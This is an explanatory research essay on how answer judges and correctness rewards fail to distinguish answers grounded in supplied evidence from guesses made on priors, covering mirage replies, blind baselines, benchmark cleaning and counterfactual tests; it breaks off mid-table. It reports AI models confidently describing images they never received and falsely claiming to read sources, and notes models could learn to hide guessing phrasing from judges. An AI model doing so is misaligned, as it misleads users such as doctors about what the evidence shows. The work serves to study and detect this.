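# Training judges to tell evidence-grounded answers from answers produced on priors alone

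## Why a correct answer does not show that the evidence was used

People often give a language model material such as a contract, a scan or a page of search results, and expect an answer drawn from it. The answer usually says or implies that it is based on the material, but sometimes it isn't. A model learns a great deal in training, and the wording of a question can give away much of the answer, so a model can be right about a document without using it. Developers train models by scoring their answers, and a score for correctness alone is the same whether or not the model used the document. Research on this problem looks for ways to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and to train models without rewarding answers that don't use the evidence.

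A doctor types that a 60-year-old man has had a fever and a productive cough for four days, with crackles at the base of the right lung. The doctor then attaches a chest X-ray and asks a model what it shows. The upload fails without an error message, so the model receives only the text. It replies that the X-ray shows consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) in the right lower lobe, consistent with pneumonia. An hour later, a radiologist looks at the actual X-ray and agrees.

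That case is invented, but it draws on published findings. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) prints the reply of OpenAI's GPT-5 to a request to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had attached. The reply is a full report in a radiologist's format, with a findings section and an overall impression. The paper warns that a failed upload can go unnoticed in this way, and that the resulting answer can be correct in every respect.

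A correct answer is still a problem here because the model would have written the same thing had the film shown a tumour. Given the doctor's text, the reply does not depend on the film, so it carries no information about it. The doctor already suspected pneumonia and now seems to have two independent signs of it, the examination and the X-ray, but really has only the examination. At most, the model has added some general medical knowledge about what such symptoms tend to mean. This does no harm with a typical patient, but it harms patients whose films show something unexpected, and finding those patients is a large part of why doctors order films.

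### Correctness, support and use

*Evidence* is the input that an answer should rest on: a document, an image, a search result, or the output of a tool. A *prior* is whatever the model can say from the question's wording and its training alone. A *source claim* is an explicit or implied statement in the answer that it comes from the evidence, such as a citation or the phrase "the film shows". A *judge* is whatever scores the answer, which may be a person, a language model instructed to grade, or a *reward model*, a model trained to output a numerical score.

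*Support* is a relation between the evidence and the words of the answer. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe a test from earlier work, in which a source supports a statement if a reader can truthfully say "according to this source" and then repeat the statement. The same sources would support the statement if a different model had written it.

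A model uses evidence when the evidence causally influences its answer. Worledge and colleagues define this kind of influence for training data, by asking what the model would have said if a given document had been absent from its training. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if removing it would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if removing it would only change the answer to "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the same idea to material in the prompt. If a passage led the model to make a statement, removing the passage should substantially change the response.

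Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt before the model answers.) In their example, a model answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output is identical whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it and then attached a document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalisation.

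The Berlin example also raises a difficulty with the idea of use, which comes in degrees. Suppose the model took "Berlin" from the document but would have said "Berlin" anyway. Removing the document leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that only checks whether the answer changes would miss this use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly address the problem by measuring how far the probability of the original response falls, which can detect a document that only made "Berlin" more likely. That helps less when the model was already close to certain, so use is hardest to establish when the prior is strongest.

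Whether an answer is correct, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the model used the evidence are separate questions. In the table below, the model is asked how much amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, a patient takes each day, and is given a clinic's letter as evidence. The correct answer is 5 mg, which is also a common dose. Every reply opens with "According to the letter".

| What happens | Correct | Supported | Used |
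|---|---|---|---|
| The letter says 5 mg, and the model takes the figure from it | yes | yes | yes |
| The letter says 5 mg, and the model answers 5 mg because the dose is common | yes | yes | no |
| The letter wrongly says 10 mg, and the model answers 5 mg because the dose is common | yes | no | no |
| The letter wrongly says 10 mg, and the model copies the error | no | yes | yes |
| The letter says 5 mg, and the model gives the 20 mg listed for another drug | no | no | yes |

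A *correct guess* is a right answer that the model produced without using the evidence. If the true dose is 5 mg and the model answers "5 mg" because that dose is common, the answer is a correct guess whether or not the letter agrees. Checking replies against the true dose will catch the copied error and the mix-up between drugs. Checking them against the letter as well will catch the 5 mg reply to a letter that says 10 mg. Neither check will catch the 5 mg guess when the letter also says 5 mg, because the answer is correct and the letter supports it, even though the reply's claim about its source is false.

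When a letter contains an error, a model that repeats the error has accurately reported what is true "according to the letter". A judge of correctness still marks that model down, and gives full marks to a model that ignored the letter and gave the correct answer.

Guessing is a problem when the user needs to know what a particular letter or film contains and the reply presents a prior as a reading of it. It is not wrong in itself. A user who only wants the capital of Germany loses nothing when the model answers from memory, and the answer "this is the usual dose, I could not find it in the letter" misleads nobody.

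### How judges enter training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by scoring the answers it writes and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The two common sources of these scores are comparisons between answers and checks against a known result (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

With comparisons, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give every answer a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B:

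P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 88% when the chosen answer leads by two points. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Over many pairs, the scores come to reproduce people's choices.

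The score depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, point out that a reward model or a human judge therefore cannot check whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer. Suppose the X-ray does arrive this time, and the model writes two reports with identical wording, one based on the film and the other on the doctor's description. Both get the same score, so the pair contributes a loss of 0.69 whatever the reward model's parameters are, and labelling one report "better" teaches it nothing. A judge that receives the whole prompt could notice that a film is missing, but the prompt doesn't show whether a film that arrived was used.

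If guesses are typically phrased differently from grounded answers, a judge could learn to mark down that phrasing. A model trained on the judge's scores could then drop the phrasing and keep guessing, because that is easier than changing how it arrives at answers.

Checking an answer against a known result needs no reward model. A short program extracts the final answer, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", as Lambert puts it, then compares it with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is convenient for arithmetic, but when the question is about a document, the user cares whether the answer came from that document, and the reward doesn't check this. Developers use this kind of reward to train search agents, which issue queries and read the results before answering. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, observe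 that getting the answer right and pointing to the passage that produced it are separate skills, and that the reward covers only the first. Asadi and colleagues suspect a similar problem in training with images, where each example contains an image, a question and an expected answer, and a model with vast knowledge of text may find it easiest to reach that answer without using the image.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used method for training a model from scores. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's score is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

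### How many correct answers are guesses

A small model shows what a judge of correctness pays for. Let *u* be the share of answers that use the evidence, and *a* the accuracy of those answers. The remaining answers are guesses, with accuracy *g*. Then

total accuracy = ua + (1 − u)g

Suppose a model uses the evidence in 60% of its answers (u = 0.6) and guesses in the rest. It is right 90% of the time when it uses the evidence (a = 0.9) and 50% of the time when it guesses (g = 0.5). Out of 100 answers, 54 are correct and based on the evidence, and 20 are correct guesses. Accuracy is therefore 74%, but about 27% of the correct answers are guesses, and the judge gives them full credit.

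The same judge gives no credit to the six answers that used the evidence and were still wrong. *CARE-3D* (2026), which describes a method for training models to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, identifies both errors, noting that a correct answer can come from language priors while the evidence is irrelevant, and that useful evidence can go uncredited because later reasoning fails. A fixed bonus for calling a tool does not help, because the model receives it regardless of what it does with the result.

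GRPO carries these errors into training. In a group with the proportions above, the average score is 0.74 and the standard deviation is about 0.44. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of +0.59, whether or not it was a guess, and each wrong answer gets −1.69, including the six that used the evidence.

Training on correctness should raise *u* by itself when answers that use the evidence are right more often than guesses, but the strength of this effect depends on the gap in accuracy. Moving a small share of answers from guessing to using the evidence changes accuracy in proportion to a − g. Here, answers that use the evidence are right 90% of the time and guesses 50%, so the gap is 0.4 and the incentive is strong. With g = 0.85 the gap shrinks to 0.05, and using evidence also requires longer reasoning and extra searches. Some training recipes penalise length, as Lambert notes, and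 a modest penalty could cancel so small a gain. Where the model's prior is right every time, every answer in the group gets the same score, the distances from the average are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

Developers also cannot tell from accuracy alone how many correct answers were guesses, because the formula has three unknowns. A model with *u* = 0.2, *a* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.7 also scores 74%, and about three quarters of its correct answers are guesses. A model that always uses the evidence and is right 74% of the time gets the same score with no guesses. Asking the questions again without the evidence gives only a rough estimate of *g*, because a model that has the evidence may guess mainly on questions where its guess is likely to be right. The formula is good enough to show the size of the problem, but it is too crude to audit a real system, partly because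 it treats evidence use as all or nothing when an answer can draw on both a document and memory.

### Detecting missing use, and not rewarding it

This leaves two practical tasks. The first is detecting whether an answer, or a model's answers in general, were based on the evidence. In the example above, that means separating the 20 correct guesses from the 54 correct answers based on the evidence. The text of an answer can be identical either way, so a detector needs more information, such as the model's answer when the evidence is removed or changed, or the model's internal states.

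The other task is to stop rewarding answers that did not use the evidence. A correct guess should earn less than a correct answer that used the evidence. When the evidence is missing, a correct guess should also earn less than an *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer or says what it lacks. Rewards for correctness instead favor the guess over the abstention. The best reply to the doctor was that no image had arrived, but a reward for matching the diagnosis gives that reply 0, while a guess earns *g* on average, or 0.5 with the numbers above.

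Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. A test that needs dozens of extra runs per answer may be fine for an audit but far too slow for training. A developer can also make guessing less rewarding without identifying any guesses, by choosing training questions on which the prior gives the wrong answer. This lowers *g* and raises the incentive to use the evidence, *a* − *g*, by the same amount.

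## Blind baselines: how often models are right with the evidence withheld

Developers need to know how well guessing works before they can make it less rewarding. They usually measure this by asking the same questions with the evidence withheld. The model's accuracy without the evidence is its *blind baseline*. Researchers have measured blind baselines for about ten years, and the results are often much higher than the question writers intended.

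### Early baselines for pictures and texts

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gets a picture and a question about it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" in one of the most widely used VQA datasets was correct 87% of the time. The question writers could see the picture, so they only asked about a clock tower if there was one. A model given only the question scored 48.2% on the whole dataset, compared with 60.4% for the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which also received the picture.

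Goyal and colleagues tried to fix the dataset by pairing pictures. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar pictures for one that gave a different answer. They found one for about four questions in five, and failed on questions such as the colour of a banana. A model that ignores the picture can get only one of each pair right, and the question-only model dropped to 43.0%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) instead rearranged the data so that the common answers in training were not the common answers in the test. If "white" was the usual answer to "what colour" questions in training, "black" might be the usual answer in the test. The question-only model fell from 48.2% to 20.2%. The 2016 winner fell from 61.0% to 34.4% even though it had the pictures, so it too had been relying on the common answers in training.

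Similar results followed for text. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave a simple text classifier only the hypothesis. It chose the right label for 67% of the examples in SNLI, a large dataset on which always choosing the most common label gets 34%. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and when asked for a contradiction they tended to use words like "nobody" and "never". According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues tested ten such datasets, and hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them. Checking whether a document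 supports a claim is much the same task, so a hypothesis-only classifier is in effect a judge that rates claims without reading the source.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, scrambled either the passages or the questions in reading comprehension datasets. One dataset, built from children's books, asks for the missing word in a sentence that follows a 20-sentence passage. When the missing word was a verb, a model without the passage scored 55.7%, and the same kind of model with the passage scored 52.5%. The passage mattered far more on SQuAD, where the answer has to be a stretch of text copied from it. The question-only model scored 4 on a 100-point measure of word overlap, against 79 for the full model. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that models did significantly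 better than chance on multiple-choice exams with no passage at all.

A small gap between blind and normal accuracy can mean that the examples are hard, rather than that the question reveals the answer. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes inference examples collected to be hard for existing models. In its second round, a model given both the premise and the hypothesis scored 43.3%, and a model given only the hypothesis scored 42.6%. The hypotheses revealed little about the answers, but the examples were so hard that reading the premise barely helped.

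### Mirage rates and mirage scores

Asadi and colleagues ran a blind baseline on the frontier models of 2025. They define a *mirage* as a confident description of an image the model was never given. To measure how often models produce one, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of replies that did neither.

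The rate averaged more than 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked to read a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate with the number BYR 3342. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to 90–100%.

The judge may inflate these rates somewhat. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used the same judging prompt with a smaller judge model, GPT-4o mini, on replies to blank images. A second judge, given a description of each image, found that 136 replies acknowledged the problem, but the first judge counted 33 of those as mirages. An error of that size would not remove the effect, and newer models show it too. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions with the images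 removed, and the models explicitly acknowledged the missing image in only 9.2% of replies.

Mirages are also biased toward disease. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

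Phantom-0 has no correct answers, so it cannot show how often a blind model is right. For that, Asadi and colleagues took six existing benchmarks and ran four models on them with and without the images. They define the *mirage score* as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' ratios averaged 70–80%. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. Goyal and colleagues' 2016 figures give a ratio of 80%, so high ratios are not new.

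Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared and beat the average radiologist by more than ten percent. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The base model had probably not memorised the questions, because it came out about nine months before the benchmark.

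The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists had not. It still shows that the wording and structure of ReXVQA contain enough clues for a model to outscore radiologists without seeing the X-rays, so a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read them. It doesn't show that the frontier models relied on the same clues. A developer who rewarded correct answers to those training questions would be rewarding the use of these clues.

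### Correcting for chance

Lucky guesses raise a model's mirage score. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. Suppose a model gets 70% of them right with the images and guesses at random without them, getting about 50% right. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, even though it learned nothing from the wording of the questions.

A simple correction subtracts the chance level from both accuracies before dividing. Asadi and colleagues give enough counts to do this for three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects and has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and both have up to five options per question. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts, with chance set at 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the others.

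| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
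| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average of the nine scores from 63% to 47%. Every model still does clearly better than chance without the images, but some of the findings change. Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, blind accuracy was larger than the extra accuracy gained from the images. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and on MicroVQA, where it scored 32 points without images and gained another 37 with them. The counts come from a separate part of the paper, so the two analyses may have used different runs.

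The correction is rough because it assumes that a model without the image picks an option even when it has no basis for choosing. A model that declines to answer or returns nothing can score below chance, and subtracting the full chance level then understates what it could have guessed.

Blind baselines also vary widely between sets of questions. Ahmed and colleagues ran five models on questions from ten sources, with and without images. On scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On MicroVQA, it was 57% without and 60% with. These averages leave out empty replies, which is probably one reason the blind figure for MicroVQA is higher than in the table above. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread for eight open models. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the models averaged 42.7% blind and 46.5% with images.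 On RefCOCO, where the task is to describe a marked region of a photo, they averaged 1.6% blind and 73.5% with images. Background knowledge often lets a model pick the most plausible of four explanations for an experiment, but it doesn't help with reading the total on an unseen invoice.

Better models still score lower without the images than with them. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports blind accuracies of 49–60% on its 960 questions, while accuracy with the images ranges from 57% to 94%. GPT-6-Luna scored 54.3% blind and 88.4% with the images, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored almost the same on both. On this benchmark, blind accuracy seems to depend more on the questions than on the model.

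### Telling the model that the image is missing

A model's accuracy without the evidence can also depend on what it is told. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In mirage mode, they sent the question without mentioning that the image was missing. In guess mode, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and give its reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode in 23, higher in guess mode in five, and tied in two.

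Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model probably works in two different ways. When it is told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. Otherwise, it invents an image that fits the question, which leads it to use patterns in the benchmark that it would not use when reasoning cautiously. This is possible, but the experiment covers only one model and one wording. It also doesn't rule out that the model simply puts less effort into a question when told to guess.

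Either way, benchmark builders will miss some guessable questions if they look for them by asking a model to guess, as they often do. MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, and GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the rest without images, about twice the chance level.

Blind accuracy also depends on the prompt and on whether the model answers. Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about those datasets in training. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images, so its blind accuracy would be a poor measure of how well it can guess. A different prompt may bring out better guesses, so a single blind run may underestimate how well a model can guess.

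### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues also propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model under comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester then deletes every question that any model got right and runs all the models on the remaining questions with images. In an optional extra step, the tester trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, if it has one, and also deletes the questions that model can answer. The results below are for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without the extra step, and the arrows show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

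| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but random guessing alone would have removed a large share. With four options, three independent random guessers all miss a question 42% of the time (0.75³), so they would have removed 58% of MMMU-Pro, compared with the 75% that the real models removed. With five options, the guessers would have removed 49%.

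Ahmed and colleagues tested the rule with five models and reached a similar conclusion. The rule flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, compared with the 69.9% it would have flagged with five random guessers. Real models can fall below the random rate because they sometimes decline to answer and tend to make the same mistakes. Excluding yes/no questions, the rule flagged only 17.5% of open-ended questions, where random guesses are almost never right.

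The low overlap between the models' correct blind answers on MicroVQA also points to luck. If a question's wording gives the answer away, several models should get it right blind. B-Clean would have removed 45% of MicroVQA if the models had all succeeded on the same questions, and 79% if their successes had been unrelated. It actually removed 77%, so one model's success on a question was almost no help in predicting whether the others had succeeded. The models may each have known different things, but much of their success was probably chance. On MMMU-Pro, the corresponding limits are 50% and 85%, and the actual figure of 75% leaves more room for shared clues.

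Repeating the blind test would separate luck from knowledge better. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes 522 visual tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or videos and 6.6% without. The blind model attempted each task three times and passed 67 at least once, but only four every time. Someone answering yes/no questions by coin toss would do better, getting all three attempts right on one in seven of the questions they got right at least once. If B-Clean deleted only questions that a model got right three times in a row, three random guessers would remove less than 5% of a four-option benchmark. B-Clean could still delete some questions because of luck, since a model can make the same lucky guess each time.

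GPT-5.1's 15.4% accuracy on the cleaned MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing, a sign that the way questions were selected lowered the score. The cleaned set contains only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so it is wrong again whenever it gives the same answer with the image. If it ignored every image and always repeated its blind answer, it would score zero, however good its guesses were on the full benchmark. The drop from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore reflects both how little the images changed the model's answers and how the questions were chosen. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with scores from models that took no part in the cleaning.

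They also report that cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks, in both cases by swapping second and third place. On MMMU-Pro the new gap between those two models is 1.1 points, or about five questions, which is well within what chance could produce. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

The models got 67–73% of the questions in the cleaned MMMU-Pro right with the images, and none of them had got any of those questions right without the images. Random guessing would give 25%, so most of the correct answers must have depended on the images.

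Before B-Clean, Gururangan and colleagues did similar filtering by splitting their test data into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best model they tested scored 86.5% overall but 72.7% on the second group. They advised against simply deleting the easy examples, because that can create new clues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" would make the word a sign that the hypothesis does not contradict the premise.

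### Writing questions that need the image

The alternative to filtering old questions is to write new ones. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from existing benchmarks, each with its original question, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions per image. For three of these, it could draw on the original question or on simpler sub-questions. For the fourth, they showed it only the image and instructed it not to describe the image or hint at its contents.

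Six open models then answered all the questions without the images, and their accuracy was between 1% and 9%. On the questions written from the image alone, accuracy was between 2.2% and 3.9%. These rates are far below the 32–50% that Asadi and colleagues found on their three multiple-choice benchmarks, so these questions appear to solve the problem of models answering correctly without the images.

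Most of the difference probably comes from the answer format and the choice of models, however, rather than the new wording. Without the images, the six models also did badly on the *original* questions, which came from ordinary benchmarks and had not been rewritten to need the image. They got 5–9% right without the images and 40–69% with them. Singla and colleagues asked for free-form answers, so a model had almost no chance of being right by luck. To save money, they also ran the blind test only on fairly small open models, whereas Asadi and colleagues tested the largest commercial ones. No one has run the large models blind on Singla and colleagues' questions, so it is not known how much the new wording would help against a model with much more knowledge.

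The new questions also show a weakness in the mirage score. One of the six models, Phi-4 Multimodal, scored 5.2% blind on the original questions and 49.8% with the images, a ratio of 10%. On the questions written from the image, it scored 3.0% and 10.0%, a ratio of 30%. By that measure the new questions are three times as guessable, even though the model answered a smaller share of them correctly without the images. The ratio rose because the model's accuracy with the images fell even more sharply, which readers can see only if both accuracies are reported.

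Writing questions this way makes the reference answers less accurate. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the reference answers for questions written from the image, compared with 12–22% for the other three kinds. A developer who trained on these questions without that review would reward many wrong answers.

Singla and colleagues used their questions for training, with GRPO and a reward for correct answers in the right format. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 21.5% to 39.3% on the questions written from the image. On 200 questions from other sources, the best trained version scored 58.4%, compared with 40.9% before training. Singla and colleagues interpret these gains as less reliance on priors. But accuracy was measured with the image present, and some of the improvement may come from better formatting or reasoning. The results are still consistent with the idea that an ordinary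 reward for correctness works better when guesses are seldom right.

### From a set of questions to a single answer

A blind baseline gives an upper limit on how many of a model's correct answers were guesses. Out of every 100 questions on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 76 right with the images and 48 right without. If it guesses no better when it ignores an image than when it has none, at most 48 of the 76 correct answers were guesses and at least 28 needed the image. The share of correct answers that were guesses could therefore be anywhere from zero to 63% (48/76), which is the mirage score.

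The uncorrected score is right for this purpose, because a lucky answer is also a correct guess. The chance-corrected 45% is better for measuring how much the model can work out from the wording and its own knowledge. Fu and colleagues use one minus the mirage score and describe it as the fraction of correct answers that required the image. It is better understood as a lower bound on that fraction. The true fraction could be lower still if the blind run understates how well the model can guess, as it would for a model that returns empty replies or does worse when told to guess.

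This makes blind baselines useful for choosing questions. If a model answers 12% of questions correctly without the documents and 89% with them, at most about one in seven of its correct answers can be guesses, so rewarding correct answers will mostly reward reading the documents. If it answers 57% correctly without the images and 60% with them, a model that never looked at the images would earn almost the same reward.

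A blind baseline gives little evidence about whether a model used the image for a single answer. If GPT-5.1 gets a question right both with and without the image, it may still have used the image when it had it, as in the Berlin example. A correct answer to a question that no model got right without the image may also be luck. On the cleaned MicroVQA, the two Gemini models were right 22–23% of the time with the images, which is about chance.

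Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Mirage Probes*, where they needed labels for individual answers to train a classifier. The classifier was meant to recognise, from a model's internal activity, when an answer given with the image was really a mirage. They tried labelling answers with B-Clean's rule, which treats an answer as safe if the model could not get the question right blind. This made the classifier substantially less accurate than labelling answers by comparing the model's replies to the same question with and without the image. Judging a single answer requires removing or changing the evidence and checking what happens to the reply.

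## Removing or altering the evidence behind a single answer

To test whether a model used the evidence for a particular answer, a tester runs it again on a *counterfactual input*, which keeps the question and instructions but removes or changes the evidence, and compares the two answers. Suppose the model is given the clinic's letter again, which lists the patient's amlodipine dose as 5 mg, and answers "5 mg". The tester deletes the line with the dose and repeats the question. If the model now answers that the letter gives no dose, the line probably influenced the first answer. If the answer is still "5 mg", the model may have ignored the line the first time, or it may have used the line then and guessed the second time because 5 mg is a common dose.

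A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also detect smaller effects, by calculating how much less likely the original answer becomes:

effect of the evidence = ln P(answer | real input) − ln P(answer | counterfactual input)

If deleting the line lowers the probability of "5 mg" from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is a drop of 0.41 in natural log probability, even though the model will usually still answer "5 mg". Many commercial providers don't share these probabilities, so testers often have to compare the answers instead.

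### What each change can show

There are several ways to change the evidence, and the same result can mean different things depending on the change.

| Change to the letter | If the answer changes | If the answer stays at 5 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the letter, or send a blank page | Something in the letter mattered, or the model noticed that it was missing | The model ignored the letter, or could answer without it |
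| Mask the line with the dose | The line mattered, if masking other lines has less effect | The model didn't need the line, because of its prior or because the dose appears elsewhere |
| Mask an unrelated line, such as the address | The answer is unstable, or masking itself disturbs the model | This is the expected result, and gives a baseline for the other tests |
| Change the dose to 10 mg | If the new answer is 10 mg, the model read the line and followed it | The model relied on its prior, or read the new dose and rejected it |
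| Add a second copy of the line | The answer is sensitive to repetition or position | The second copy added nothing, which says little about the first |

Of these changes, only contradicting the evidence lets a tester predict a specific new answer. A model can drop "5 mg" after a deletion for many reasons, but it is unlikely to switch to "10 mg" by accident just when the dose in the letter changes to "10 mg".

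Masking an unrelated part is a control. *Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to answer questions about images, measures how much altering the region thought to contain the evidence lowers the log-probability of an answer, and compares this with the drop from altering similar regions elsewhere in the image. In the letter example, if masking the dose has an effect of 0.41 and masking other lines of the same length has an average effect of 0.10, only 0.31 is specific to the dose.

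In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave the model Qwen-3 8B five retrieved passages for each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each question, they picked one passage, preferably one that the model said it had used and that the dataset lists as necessary. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy.

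| Passage | Correct answers | Grounding | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Removed | 28.5% | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Grounding here is the share of the passages the model cites as used that the dataset lists as necessary. Some of the fall in grounding is automatic, because the model could no longer cite the removed passage, which was usually a necessary one. Confidence error is the gap between the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model did not lower its confidence enough to match its lower accuracy.

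Replacement had almost the same effect as removal because the new passages lacked the answer but didn't contradict it. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was 35.4% whether the replacement was chosen for its similarity to the original or at random. Neither kind of replacement tests whether the model would follow a passage that contradicts its prior.

On 100 of the questions, removing the passage lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 69% to 48%. It kept about 70% of its original accuracy, while Qwen-3 8B kept about half. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 had learned more of the answers in training. If so, removing evidence becomes a weaker test as models learn more.

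### Answers the model already knew

An answer is *over-determined* when the evidence and the prior could each have produced it alone, as in the Berlin example. Deleting the evidence leaves the prior in place, so the answer doesn't change. Changing what the letter says works better because the letter and the prior then support different answers.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 answers ignored the evidence. A model that ignored the evidence usually repeats its answer after any change to it (90% of the time), but not always, because it may guess differently or notice that something is missing. A model that used the evidence repeats its answer 50% of the time after a deletion, because it often knows the answer anyway, but only 10% of the time after a contradiction.

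| Test | Unchanged answers that ignored the evidence | Unchanged answers that used it | Chance that an unchanged answer ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 36/66 = 55% |
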